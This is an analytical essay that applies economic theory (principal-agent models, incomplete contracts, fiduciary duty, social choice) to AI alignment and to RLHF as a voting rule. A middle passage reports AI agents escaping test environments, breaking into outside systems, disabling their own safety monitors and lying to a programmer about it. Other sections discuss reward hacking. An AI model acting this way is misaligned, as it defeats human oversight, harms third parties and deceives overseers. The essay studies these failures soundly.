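Data externalities can also be beneficial. Dwork (2011) describes Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study harms her whether or not she took part. It also helps her, because she learns of the danger and enters a programme to quit. A tax on medical data might spare people like Mary the higher premium but also deprive them of the warning.

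When sharing personal data helps others more than it harms them, people may share too little if the choice is left to them. Differential privacy removes a reason to refuse, but it doesn't give people a reason to contribute, since a study will reach nearly the same result without any one person's data. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) gives the example of contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities aimed for 60% of the population to use them, and although lower uptake also helped, each person who opted out made the app less useful to everyone else.

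Viljoen compares two imaginary organisations that record every household's water use. Watercorp sells what it learns to advertisers, insurers and employers. Waterorg, a public authority in a drought-prone region, uses the same data to share out water fairly. A resident who objects to Waterorg's plans can't change them by withholding her data, because Waterorg can learn the same things from similar households. If many people withhold theirs, the plans get worse, and the poorest and driest districts suffer most. Consent and payment rules treat both organisations alike. Viljoen wants the people affected to decide together what data an organisation may collect and for what purpose, and would accept compulsory collection by Waterorg if they all had a real say. Kasy draws the same conclusion from the insurance case, as part of his wider argument for democratic control.

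A vote can still harm a minority. In the insurance example, four-fifths of the customers gain 520 euros each from the sale of the records, so a majority would approve it. Viljoen recognises this problem but leaves open how to protect minority interests and who should count as the relevant public. Rules on how the records are used may help more than a vote on whether to collect them. If the law let doctors study the records but barred insurers from pricing by the risk factor, high-risk patients would keep both the medical benefits and the 1,000-euro premium. The other customers would still pay 1,000 euros for cover that costs 500 to provide.

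## When the operator's goal is not society's goal

The health insurer's algorithm in the last example worked as intended, and high-risk patients still lost out. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, define two kinds of alignment that help describe such cases. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The insurer's system is directly aligned, but whether it is socially aligned depends on how the losses of high-risk patients weigh against the gains of other customers.

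Korinek and Balwit illustrate a failure of direct alignment with Ted, who wants a résumé-screening system without racial bias and therefore leaves race out of the training data. The system still reproduces the racial bias in past hiring because it uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. They illustrate a failure of social alignment with Mark, whose recommendation system maximises engagement on a social network. Mark learns that the system is sharply increasing political polarisation and leaves it running.

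In another version of Mark's story, the polarisation dismays him. He hadn't considered it when he set the goal, so direct alignment has failed. The software and its effects are the same in both versions, so nobody could tell from examining the system which failure had occurred. They would have to find out what Mark wants, perhaps by watching what he does once he knows about the polarisation.

An operator has good reason to fix a direct failure, which can occur when the operator works out the goal, conveys it to the system, or relies on the system to carry it out. If a user tells a phone assistant to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. and it rings his boss instead of his brother, who is in the contact list as Jonathan, the problem is in conveying the goal. Better engineering can help with all of these failures, but not when the operator's own goal conflicts with society's, as when Mark leaves his system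 running. For social alignment, Korinek and Balwit therefore turn to norms, laws and taxes.

They also have to say what society's goals are, and Arrow's theorem is an obstacle to a complete ranking. They therefore use only the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees, for example that saving lives is good and discriminating against minorities is bad. A system is socially misaligned if its choices contradict these. This standard is usable but weak, because it doesn't cover questions on which people disagree, such as how much politics a feed should show. A platform could pick the feed that is best for Ana and worst for Chloe and still count as socially aligned.

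### Russell and Kasy on alignment

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, warns that we may "imbue machines with objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own". Korinek and Balwit object that it isn't clear who "our" refers to. The misalignment Russell describes is between humans and a machine. In an extreme example, a 2003 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible eliminates humans because they might turn it off. No one, including the owner of the paper clip factory, wants this outcome.

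Kasy argues in *The Means of Prediction* that the real conflict is between the people who control the machines and everyone else. A social network that maximises ad clicks may increase its owner's profits while harming teenagers' mental health. The company doesn't bear that harm, and its algorithm is working as the company intended. Autor finds this argument persuasive and applies it to the chatbot Grok, which produced Nazi propaganda in 2025. Elon Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, but Autor sees a conflict between Grok's owners and the public. The argument seems less convincing for Grok than for a social network like Facebook, because it is hard to see what Grok's owners gained from the propaganda.

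Unlike Russell's account, Kasy's can explain why a harm continues for years after everyone has heard about it. Kasy's view also implies that progress on direct alignment can make things worse, because a system that follows its operator more reliably does more damage when the operator's interests conflict with other people's.

But we can learn little from this about systems that act against their own operator, and several such cases were documented in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. The agents also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs. That month, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era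 of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model took unwanted actions of kinds that existing tests had not caught.

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes two more cases that followed in October. One agent, instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

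Some incidents are caused as much by people as by the AI system. For example, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

OpenAI had nothing to gain from a break-in at Hugging Face or an agent without a monitor, so these cases fit Russell's account much better than Kasy's. They also support Tao's complaint that Kasy's book concentrates on systems that predict. Conflicts of interest still affect how often such failures happen. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer 3 million euros and prevent expected losses of 2 million to the developer and 4 million to outsiders. The safeguard is worth 3 million more than it costs, but the developer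 would lose 1 million by paying for it. Such a developer accepts a higher risk of a break-in than the outsiders would, even though it doesn't want one. Kasy's remedy, public control over objectives, might get the safeguard built, but it wouldn't make an agent follow the objective it had been given.

### Rewarding what can be measured

Economists have studied delegation for decades as the principal-agent problem. The principal delegates a task, and the agent, in this narrower sense of the word, carries it out. For example, an employer ties a worker's pay to results because the worker has their own interests and the employer can't see how hard they are working. This encourages effort, but it also makes the worker's income depend on luck, and most workers want extra pay for bearing that risk.

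Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. In a simple version, the worker puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one. The employer observes x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck, and pays

w = αx + β,

where β is a fixed wage and α is a bonus for each unit of measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking.

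Suppose a worker divides ten units of effort between two tasks, and the value of the work is t₁ · t₂, the product of the effort spent on each. On a fixed wage, the worker is equally happy with any division and does what the employer asks, so the employer can ask for an even split, which produces 5 × 5 = 25. Now the employer adds a bonus, however small, for the one task that is measured. Every unit of effort moved to that task raises the worker's pay, so the worker moves all of it and produces 10 × 0 = 0. A larger bonus might persuade the worker to put in 20 units, but they would all go to the measured task and the value would still be 0.

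Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result. If neglecting the unmeasured task makes the work worthless, and the worker cares only about total effort, then the best pay scheme of this form is a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. If the value were the sum of the two efforts instead of their product, the bonus would do no harm, because 10 + 0 equals 5 + 5.

Most jobs lie between these extremes. Leaving out risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is

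α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an extra hour of test preparation is worth 10 euros to a school and an hour of discussion is worth 16. If each extra hour of preparation displaces half an hour of discussion, the school loses 8 euros of discussion, so the best bonus is 10 − 8 = 2 euros. If it displaces a whole hour, the best bonus is 10 − 16 = −6 euros, and the school would do better to discourage test preparation.

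Real contracts show something like this pattern. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra sale, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus, although the restaurants are very similar. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, which is hard to measure, and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

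In an AI system, the objective function takes the place of pay. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle a group of targets that gave points, and never finished the race. Kasy gives the example of an employment agency whose algorithm maximises the share of proposed matches that end in a job. If job seekers face penalties for refusing, the algorithm can score well by placing people in jobs beneath their skills.

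Kasy adds that the problem gets worse as algorithms get better at maximising. In the ten-unit example, a weak algorithm might shift the split from 5 and 5 to 7 and 3, which still yields 21. A stronger one might reach 9 and 1, which yields 9, and a perfect one would reach 10 and 0, which yields nothing. Kasy concludes that there may be many settings where we shouldn't use powerful algorithms. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI, and argues that AI is an unusually transparent case because the structure of its performance measure can be inspected.

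As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer who can't measure a task restrict the worker's other activities, so that fewer of them compete with it for the worker's effort. An operator can likewise deny an AI agent permission to alter its own monitor, and then doesn't have to decide how many points a working monitor should be worth.

### Learning goals from behaviour

When an objective is difficult to write down, an algorithm might learn it instead. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would make people's observed behaviour optimal, much as economists infer preferences from choices. Kasy argues that this can correct the weights on outcomes in the data but can't add missing outcomes.

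Suppose a teacher can run a drill, which adds 8 points to the class's test scores, or a discussion, which adds 5 points and 6 units of curiosity. She values a point and a unit of curiosity equally, so she chooses the discussion, which is worth 11 to her, over the drill, which is worth 8. In data that contain only test scores, she appears to give up 3 points for nothing. An algorithm using these data would have to infer that she dislikes high scores or makes mistakes. Test scores from a million more lessons wouldn't help, because they don't measure curiosity.

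The algorithm does better if the data also show which kind of lesson she chose, since it can then give discussions a separate value. But it still has no information about what makes them valuable. If a publisher offers a scripted discussion that adds 6 points and no curiosity, the algorithm will rank it above a real discussion because it adds one more point, even though the scripted one is worth 6 to the teacher and the real one is worth 11.

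The limit that Kasy calls fundamental is a limit on what an algorithm can learn from a particular dataset. The school could start asking pupils what they are curious about, and the algorithm could then use that data, though it would be only as good as the pupils' answers. It also matters whose behaviour the algorithm observes. From Mark's decisions it could learn that he values engagement and doesn't much mind polarisation. An algorithm that learned this perfectly would be directly aligned with Mark but no better for anyone else.

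### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts. People may also leave gaps on purpose until they know more. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

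Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as normal and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument about language models. A complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output, and people struggle to translate their values into rewards.

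Yet most people work under incomplete contracts, and law and custom fill the gaps. A robot rewarded only for the number of boxes it carries across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A human mover on the same terms will walk around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases either. The mover knows that the employer could charge for the damage or fire them, and would probably also feel bad about breaking the vase.

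Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to treat that condemnation as a reason against taking them. They doubt that a fixed rule such as "change as little as possible" would be enough. If the boxes contained medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, few people would care about the vase, unless it was sacred to them.

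Since they wrote this in 2018, language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which has made it much easier to predict what people would condemn. But a system can predict condemnation without counting it against an action. The agent that removed its monitor may well have had enough information to predict that the programmer would object.

They also borrow the standard advice to sell the business to the worker, who then has a reason to care about all of its profits. The reward for a system that tags photographs could also depend on advertising revenue, staff retention and bad publicity. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, it probably harmed the company on all three measures. A broader reward brings the system closer to what its operator wants, but it protects outsiders only when harm to them also hurts the company. It would do nothing about polarisation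 on Mark's network if users kept coming back.

### One system, several principals

An AI system often serves more than one party. Suppose a travel assistant can recommend one of two hotels. After the price of the room, hotel A is worth 50 euros to the user and hotel B is worth 40, but B also pays the assistant's developer a commission of 15 euros. B gives the user and developer more in total, 55 euros against 50. But a user who follows a recommendation to book B is 10 euros worse off than with A, and may never find out.

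The law has long dealt with this problem through fiduciaries, trusted agents such as lawyers and trustees who owe their principals loyalty and care beyond the terms of any contract. Clients can't specify or check everything an expert does, so courts review the expert's conduct afterwards and fill in what the contract left out. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) propose a way to build AI systems that meet these duties. The designer identifies the principals, assesses their best interests, combines those interests if there are several principals, and only then builds a system that serves them loyally. With the user as its principal, the travel assistant would have to recommend A. The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 already imposes a similar duty on companies that manage people's data on their behalf.

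When a trustee's beneficiaries disagree, the trustee has a duty of impartiality. The trustee must not let self-interest or favouritism affect the balance between them, but may treat them unequally. Company directors, for example, may weigh different classes of shareholders differently as circumstances change. An office assistant scheduling a meeting could therefore choose the time that suits Ana or the time that suits Boris, but it couldn't favour Ana because her department pays for the software. The duty rules out bad reasons for choosing particular welfare weights, but the designer still has to choose the weights.

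Loyalty is also owed only to principals. A lawyer can be perfectly loyal to a client and do great harm to the other side. Fiduciary duties are therefore mainly a tool for direct alignment. A designer could extend them by counting everyone affected as a principal, but that brings back the problem of aggregation. Giving each party its own AI agent avoids that problem but leaves the agents to bargain with one another.

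### How far the comparison with workers holds

Workers have interests of their own before anyone hires them, whereas an AI system's designer chooses its goal. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge, the designer's and the system's goals should therefore match in principle. This difference matters less than it might seem, because the worker in the ten-unit example didn't care which task they did, and the bonus alone was enough to ruin the result. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system with no selfish interests, provided that training fits its behaviour to the reward.

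The remedy is harder to transfer to AI systems. A fixed wage works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume that people will do some work without a bonus. A system that learns only from rewards can't learn anything if every action earns the same reward. The nearest equivalent is probably to start with a model that already behaves reasonably and limit how far the reward can change it, as RLHF does with a penalty for straying from the starting model. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which treats the language model as the agent in a contract problem, also limits the model's response to rewards, using a term that keeps its choices somewhat random. Other parts of the theory don't apply to language models, such as the need to pay an agent extra when its reward is uncertain.

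Korinek and Balwit think the two problems are more alike than they look. An employer can't remove a worker's dislike of hard work and uses pay to work around it, just as programmers have to work around parts of their software that they can't change. People also try to change one another's goals directly, as parents do with children and military leaders with soldiers.

The comparison is also weak because the mover avoids the vase partly for fear of losing the job, while a fine or dismissal has no obvious counterpart for a robot. Such penalties can still influence the robot's operator. Korinek and Balwit argue that rules for operators are enough only if operators obey them and the systems do what the operators want. If either condition fails, Korinek and Balwit would add rules for the systems themselves, such as requiring unbiased lending decisions.

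Private information is also a problem here, because a designer knows the reward function but may not know what goal the system has learned. This is why OpenAI struggled to explain its agents' behaviour in October. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest borrowing an idea from the economist Michael Spence, who showed that a qualification can identify able workers if it is sufficiently harder for less able ones to obtain. Human correction interferes more with a badly aligned system's goal, because it changes more of what the system would have done. A system's willingness to ask for human input could therefore be a sign that it is well aligned. They note that this could fail if the system asks often about decisions that matter little to its goal and makes the others without asking.

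## Training on human feedback as a voting rule

In RLHF, the reward model gives each response one score, even when the people comparing responses disagree. Fitting these scores is a statistical procedure that works as a voting rule, the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers call the people who compare responses annotators. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links their choices to the scores. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response y to response z depends only on the gap between the two scores, r(y) and r(z):

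P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most likely, which is the same as minimising the loss

Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))),

with one term for each comparison. If the winner's score is 2 higher than the loser's, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss, and if it is 2 lower, the comparison adds 2.13. When 55 of 100 people prefer A to B, the loss is lowest with A's score 0.2 above B's, because σ(0.2) is about 0.55.

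The model treats annotators as interchangeable judges of one quality who sometimes make mistakes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the same training does when annotators really want different things. They proved that it ranks responses by Borda score, which is the average share of people who prefer a response to a randomly chosen alternative. This is the earlier Borda count on a different scale. In that count, first place among three options earns two points, one for each rival beaten.

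Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose there are so many comparisons that we know the exact share of people, P(y, z), who prefer each response y to each response z. Suppose also that every response can have any score, and that all pairs come up equally often. If we change r(y) slightly, the loss changes in proportion to

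Σ over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

At the minimum this must be zero for every response, so

average of P(y, z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the average win rate the model predicts for y. If we count each response as tying with itself, the right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo found the equation in 1929 while working on how to rank players in a tournament.

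### Three responses and 100 annotators

Suppose 100 annotators rank three responses as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 annotators | A | B | C |
| 45 annotators | B | C | A |

A wins its majority contests against both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 100 to 0. The Borda scores are (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55 for A, (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725 for B and (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225 for C, so training ranks B first.

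Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these results gives scores of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The next table compares the model's predictions with the annotators' choices.

| | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model's predictions are wrong for all three contests, but they give the right average win rate for each response. For instance, A's predicted average is (37% + 73%)/2 = 55%. More comparisons wouldn't fix the errors, because no three scores fit all three results.

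There is a case for B, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and that its critics complain this rewards blandness. The winner's dependence on a technical detail of how developers prepare the data seems harder to defend. Many developers replace the individual judgements on each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first.

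The reinforcement learning that follows can make the model give the highest-reward response almost every time, even if that response's lead is small. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting model's probability of giving response y by e^(k·r(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where k measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. If the starting model gives each response a third of the time, then at k = 1 the trained model gives B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. At k = 10, it gives B more than 99% of the time and A, the majority's favourite, less than 1%.

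### Near-copies

If the annotators had compared only A and B, A would have led by 55% to 45%. Suppose C is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Adding C doesn't change anyone's preference between A and B, but it raises B's average from 0.45 to 0.725 because every annotator prefers B to C, while A's average stays at 0.55. This is the failure of independence that we saw with Arrow's conditions.

Defenders of Borda can reply that C's position is informative, because the 45 people who ranked two responses above A presumably dislike it more than if they had ranked only one above it. This argument is fair when the two responses differ in substance, but not when they give the same answer in different words.

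Language models often express one answer in many ways, so feedback data can easily contain near-copies. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that adding a near-copy should hardly change any existing score, and that the copy should get almost the same score as the original. They prove that standard training does not meet these conditions.

Their remedy represents responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weights each response by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. A response and its near-copy therefore split roughly the weight that the original would have alone.

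Suppose annotators compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Romance beats both art and food by 60% to 40%, and art beats food by 75% to 25%. Romance leads with a Borda score of 0.60, and art has 0.575. If we add a second description of food that people like exactly as much as the first, art's score rises to (0.40 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.63 and overtakes romance's. With the weights, the two food descriptions together count as much as one did before, so romance leads again.

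Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, using the same model to simulate annotators with three different tastes. Adding near-copies changed the top topic from romance to art under standard training, but barely affected the scores under the weighted version. This is a single simulated case, and they don't claim to know how common the problem is in practice.

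The weights don't make A win in the example with 100 annotators, however. If A has a weight of 1/2 and B and C have 1/4 each, B's weighted average is 0.60 and A's is 0.525 (again counting a response as tying with itself). The guarantee assumes that people split about evenly between near-copies, but here everybody prefers B to C. Merging B and C into one answer before training would put A first again, and Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses. But someone then has to decide which responses are similar enough to group, and two pieces of medical advice that differ only by the word "not" shouldn't count as copies.

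### Overruling a unanimous preference

So far we have assumed that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. It proves that the trained model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

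An example with two features, detail and warmth, shows how this happens. Response P has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, Q has 1 of each, and R has neither. Of 100 annotators, 60 gain 1 from each unit of detail and 40 lose 1. All 100 gain 0.8 from each unit of warmth. The 60 rank the responses P, Q, R. The other 40 rank them R, Q, P, because they gain 0.8 from Q's warmth but lose 1 from its detail, and P has the same warmth with more detail.

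Every contest therefore ends 60 to 40. Q beats R with more detail and more warmth, and P beats Q by the same margin with only more detail. The fitted model therefore gives detail a weight of 0.27 and warmth a weight of 0. The 40 people who chose R over Q liked Q's warmth, but their choice doesn't show that.

Two responses, S and T, are almost identical, but S has 0.015 more warmth and 0.01 less detail. Everyone prefers S, because the extra warmth adds 0.012 to its value for each person and the missing detail subtracts only 0.01 for the detail-lovers. But the model scores T higher. Adding this comparison to the data as often as the others moves the weights to about 0.23 for detail and 0.08 for warmth, which still leaves T ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Ge and colleagues' proof also relies on a tiny difference like this, so that the unanimous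 comparison has little effect on the fit.

The choice between S and T matters very little. The more serious error is that the model gives almost no weight to warmth, which everybody values, and this would also affect comparisons between responses that differ a great deal. Developers could correct it by collecting comparisons between responses that differ mainly in warmth, if they knew warmth was the missing feature.

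The theorem covers a broad class of loss functions, including Bradley-Terry, and Halpern and colleagues report that later work extends it to richer reward models. The theorem shows that reversals are possible but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Ge and colleagues also design a rule that always respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority on every pair whenever the model can represent such a ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates these two conditions less often than standard training, on synthetic and real data.

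### How strongly people care

Comparisons record which response someone prefers, but not by how much. Suppose 60% of users get a utility of 0.1 from response X and 0 from Y, while the other 40% get 0.9 from Y and 0 from X. Choosing X, the majority's favourite, gives an average utility of 0.06, a sixth of the 0.36 that Y would give.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot to help American students with college admissions, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The omission is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

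Real people aren't perfectly consistent, so their choices carry some information about how strongly they prefer a response. Someone with a weak preference will sometimes pick the other response, while someone with a strong preference almost never will. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this by giving each user their own utilities between 0 and 1. A user picks x over y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how consistent people are. The more consistent they are, the less their choices reveal about the strength of their preferences. In the example with X and Y, Y wins 57% of comparisons at β = 1 and 56% at β = 10. At β = 20, even the people with a weak preference for X pick it 88% of the time, and Y's share falls to 47%.

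### Lotteries and Nash learning

A model can also be trained on comparisons without scores. Scores always put responses in a single order, but majority preferences can form a cycle, as Condorcet's paradox shows. Suppose 30 annotators rank A, B, C, 40 rank B, C, A, and 30 rank C, A, B. Then A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Standard training picks B, which has the highest Borda score, although a majority prefers A to B.

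A maximal lottery picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. Here it picks A with probability 0.4, B with 0.4 and C with 0.2. Against A, a random draw from the lottery loses by 20 points when it is B and wins by 40 when it is C, and these margins cancel out because B is twice as likely as C. The margins also cancel out against B and against C. When one response beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so in the example with 100 annotators it picks A, with or without the paraphrase. Exact copies don't affect how often the lottery gives a particular answer, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can.

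Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole language model. Developers first train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The language model then plays a game against versions of itself, in which the side that produces the preferred response wins. Training moves towards an equilibrium, where no other model could win more than half of the comparisons against the trained model. As in RLHF, a penalty normally keeps the model close to its starting point.

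As a result, a user may ask the same question twice and get answers that reflect opposite views. That may be welcome in a creative writing tool, but it would make a tax adviser useless. Nash learning also follows the majority when there are only two responses, so at β = 20 it picks X, as RLHF does.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz and colleagues compare the two methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method delivers. They start with the case where training may move as far as it likes from the starting model, and each user makes one comparison. No method can then guarantee a distortion below

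D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 once β is large. Nash learning achieves exactly this. Borda, and so RLHF, can do no better than about β when β is large, and no worse than D² at any β.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 0.3 more | Nash learning (best possible) | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 82% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 95% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

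Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that β = 10 and there are many responses. About 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response. The remaining users get 0 from a and 0.01 from each of the others. Every comparison then splits 50:50. In comparisons involving a, the few users who strongly favour it are balanced by the many who slightly favour the alternative. Response a gives an average utility of 0.048, five times as much as any other, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from the rest, so a method that relies on them can do no better than pick a response at random.

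The proof that Nash learning never does worse is short. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. The curve σ is steepest at zero and flattens out, so a strong preference moves someone's choices less per unit of utility than a weak one does. It follows that for any x and y,

(share preferring x to y) − 1/2 ≤ β · (U(x)/4 − ℓ·U(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

Let x be the Nash model's output and y the best possible output. The Nash model wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent, so the left side of the inequality is at least zero. U(y)/U(x) is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. Borda only guarantees that the winner does well against an average response, so its proof must use the inequality twice, which gives a bound of D².

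The gap becomes much larger when training has to stay close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. To put numbers on their example, suppose β = 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. One user in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from b and 0 from a and c. Everyone else gets 0.1 from a, 0 from b and 1 from c. Almost everyone prefers c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (0.025% of the time against 0.022%) because of the few users who value b. If nearly all comparisons involve c, b ends up with a higher score than a. If the starting model also hardly ever produces c, training can only choose between a and b. RLHF chooses b, which has an average utility of 0.0002, over a, which has an average of 0.1.

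That is a loss by a factor of 500, but b's score comes out ahead only if c appears in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as a or b, even though the model almost never writes c. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. The analysis covers a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be. When the comparisons have the same mix of responses as the starting model, this version's distortion is at most proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so this seems to be a refinement of the earlier result.

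On this evidence, Nash learning mainly protects against badly balanced comparisons. A developer who asks annotators to compare the model's own responses needs this protection less. All these figures are worst cases and measure only the total loss. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examines who bears that loss.

The same results apply to some public rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena showed users answers from two anonymous models, asked which was better, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked below it, and that the ranking can depend heavily on which models the site pairs. This dependence matters in practice because the site showed new and highly ranked models more often.

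### Asking each person twice

One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one in which each half strongly prefers a different response, because both populations split 50:50. The difference matters to a developer who wants to maximise the product or the minimum of people's utilities, since either objective can rank a response that suits everybody moderately well above one that divides people, even if their total utilities are equal.

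Asking the same person a second question helps because the two answers can be linked. In the example where 4.8% of users love response a, if each person compares a with b and then a with c, about 26% pick a both times, because the users who love it always do. If they instead compare b with a and then b with c, 25% pick b both times. The difference is small, but with enough users it is enough to show which response has the passionate supporters. Halpern and colleagues describe two recent proofs that, under mild conditions on the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then maximise the sum, the product, the minimum or any other social welfare function.

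Collecting the second comparison isn't enough if the training method ignores who gave it. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit D applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses all its majority contests, however many comparisons each person makes. RLHF and Nash learning are both such methods. They will rarely pick a response that a few people badly need if most people mildly dislike it, because that response loses all its majority contests.

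Developers could also collect other signs of how strongly people prefer one response to another. Researchers have studied asking people to pick the best of three responses, and timing how long they take to choose. These methods should cost little compared with asking people to put numbers on their utilities.

### Keeping several reward models

Another option is to represent the annotators' preferences with more than one set of scores. Two reward models would be enough for the 100 annotators, one ranking the responses A, B, C with a weight of 55% and the other ranking them B, C, A with a weight of 45%. Together they reproduce all three results exactly, which no single set of scores could do.

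Developers usually build such an ensemble by sorting annotators into groups, using demographic data or patterns in their choices, and training a reward model for each group. Halpern and colleagues have also developed a method that doesn't require groups. It searches for a small set of weighted reward models that split between two responses in the same proportions as people do. If 55% of people prefer A to B, for example, models with 55% of the total weight should score A higher.

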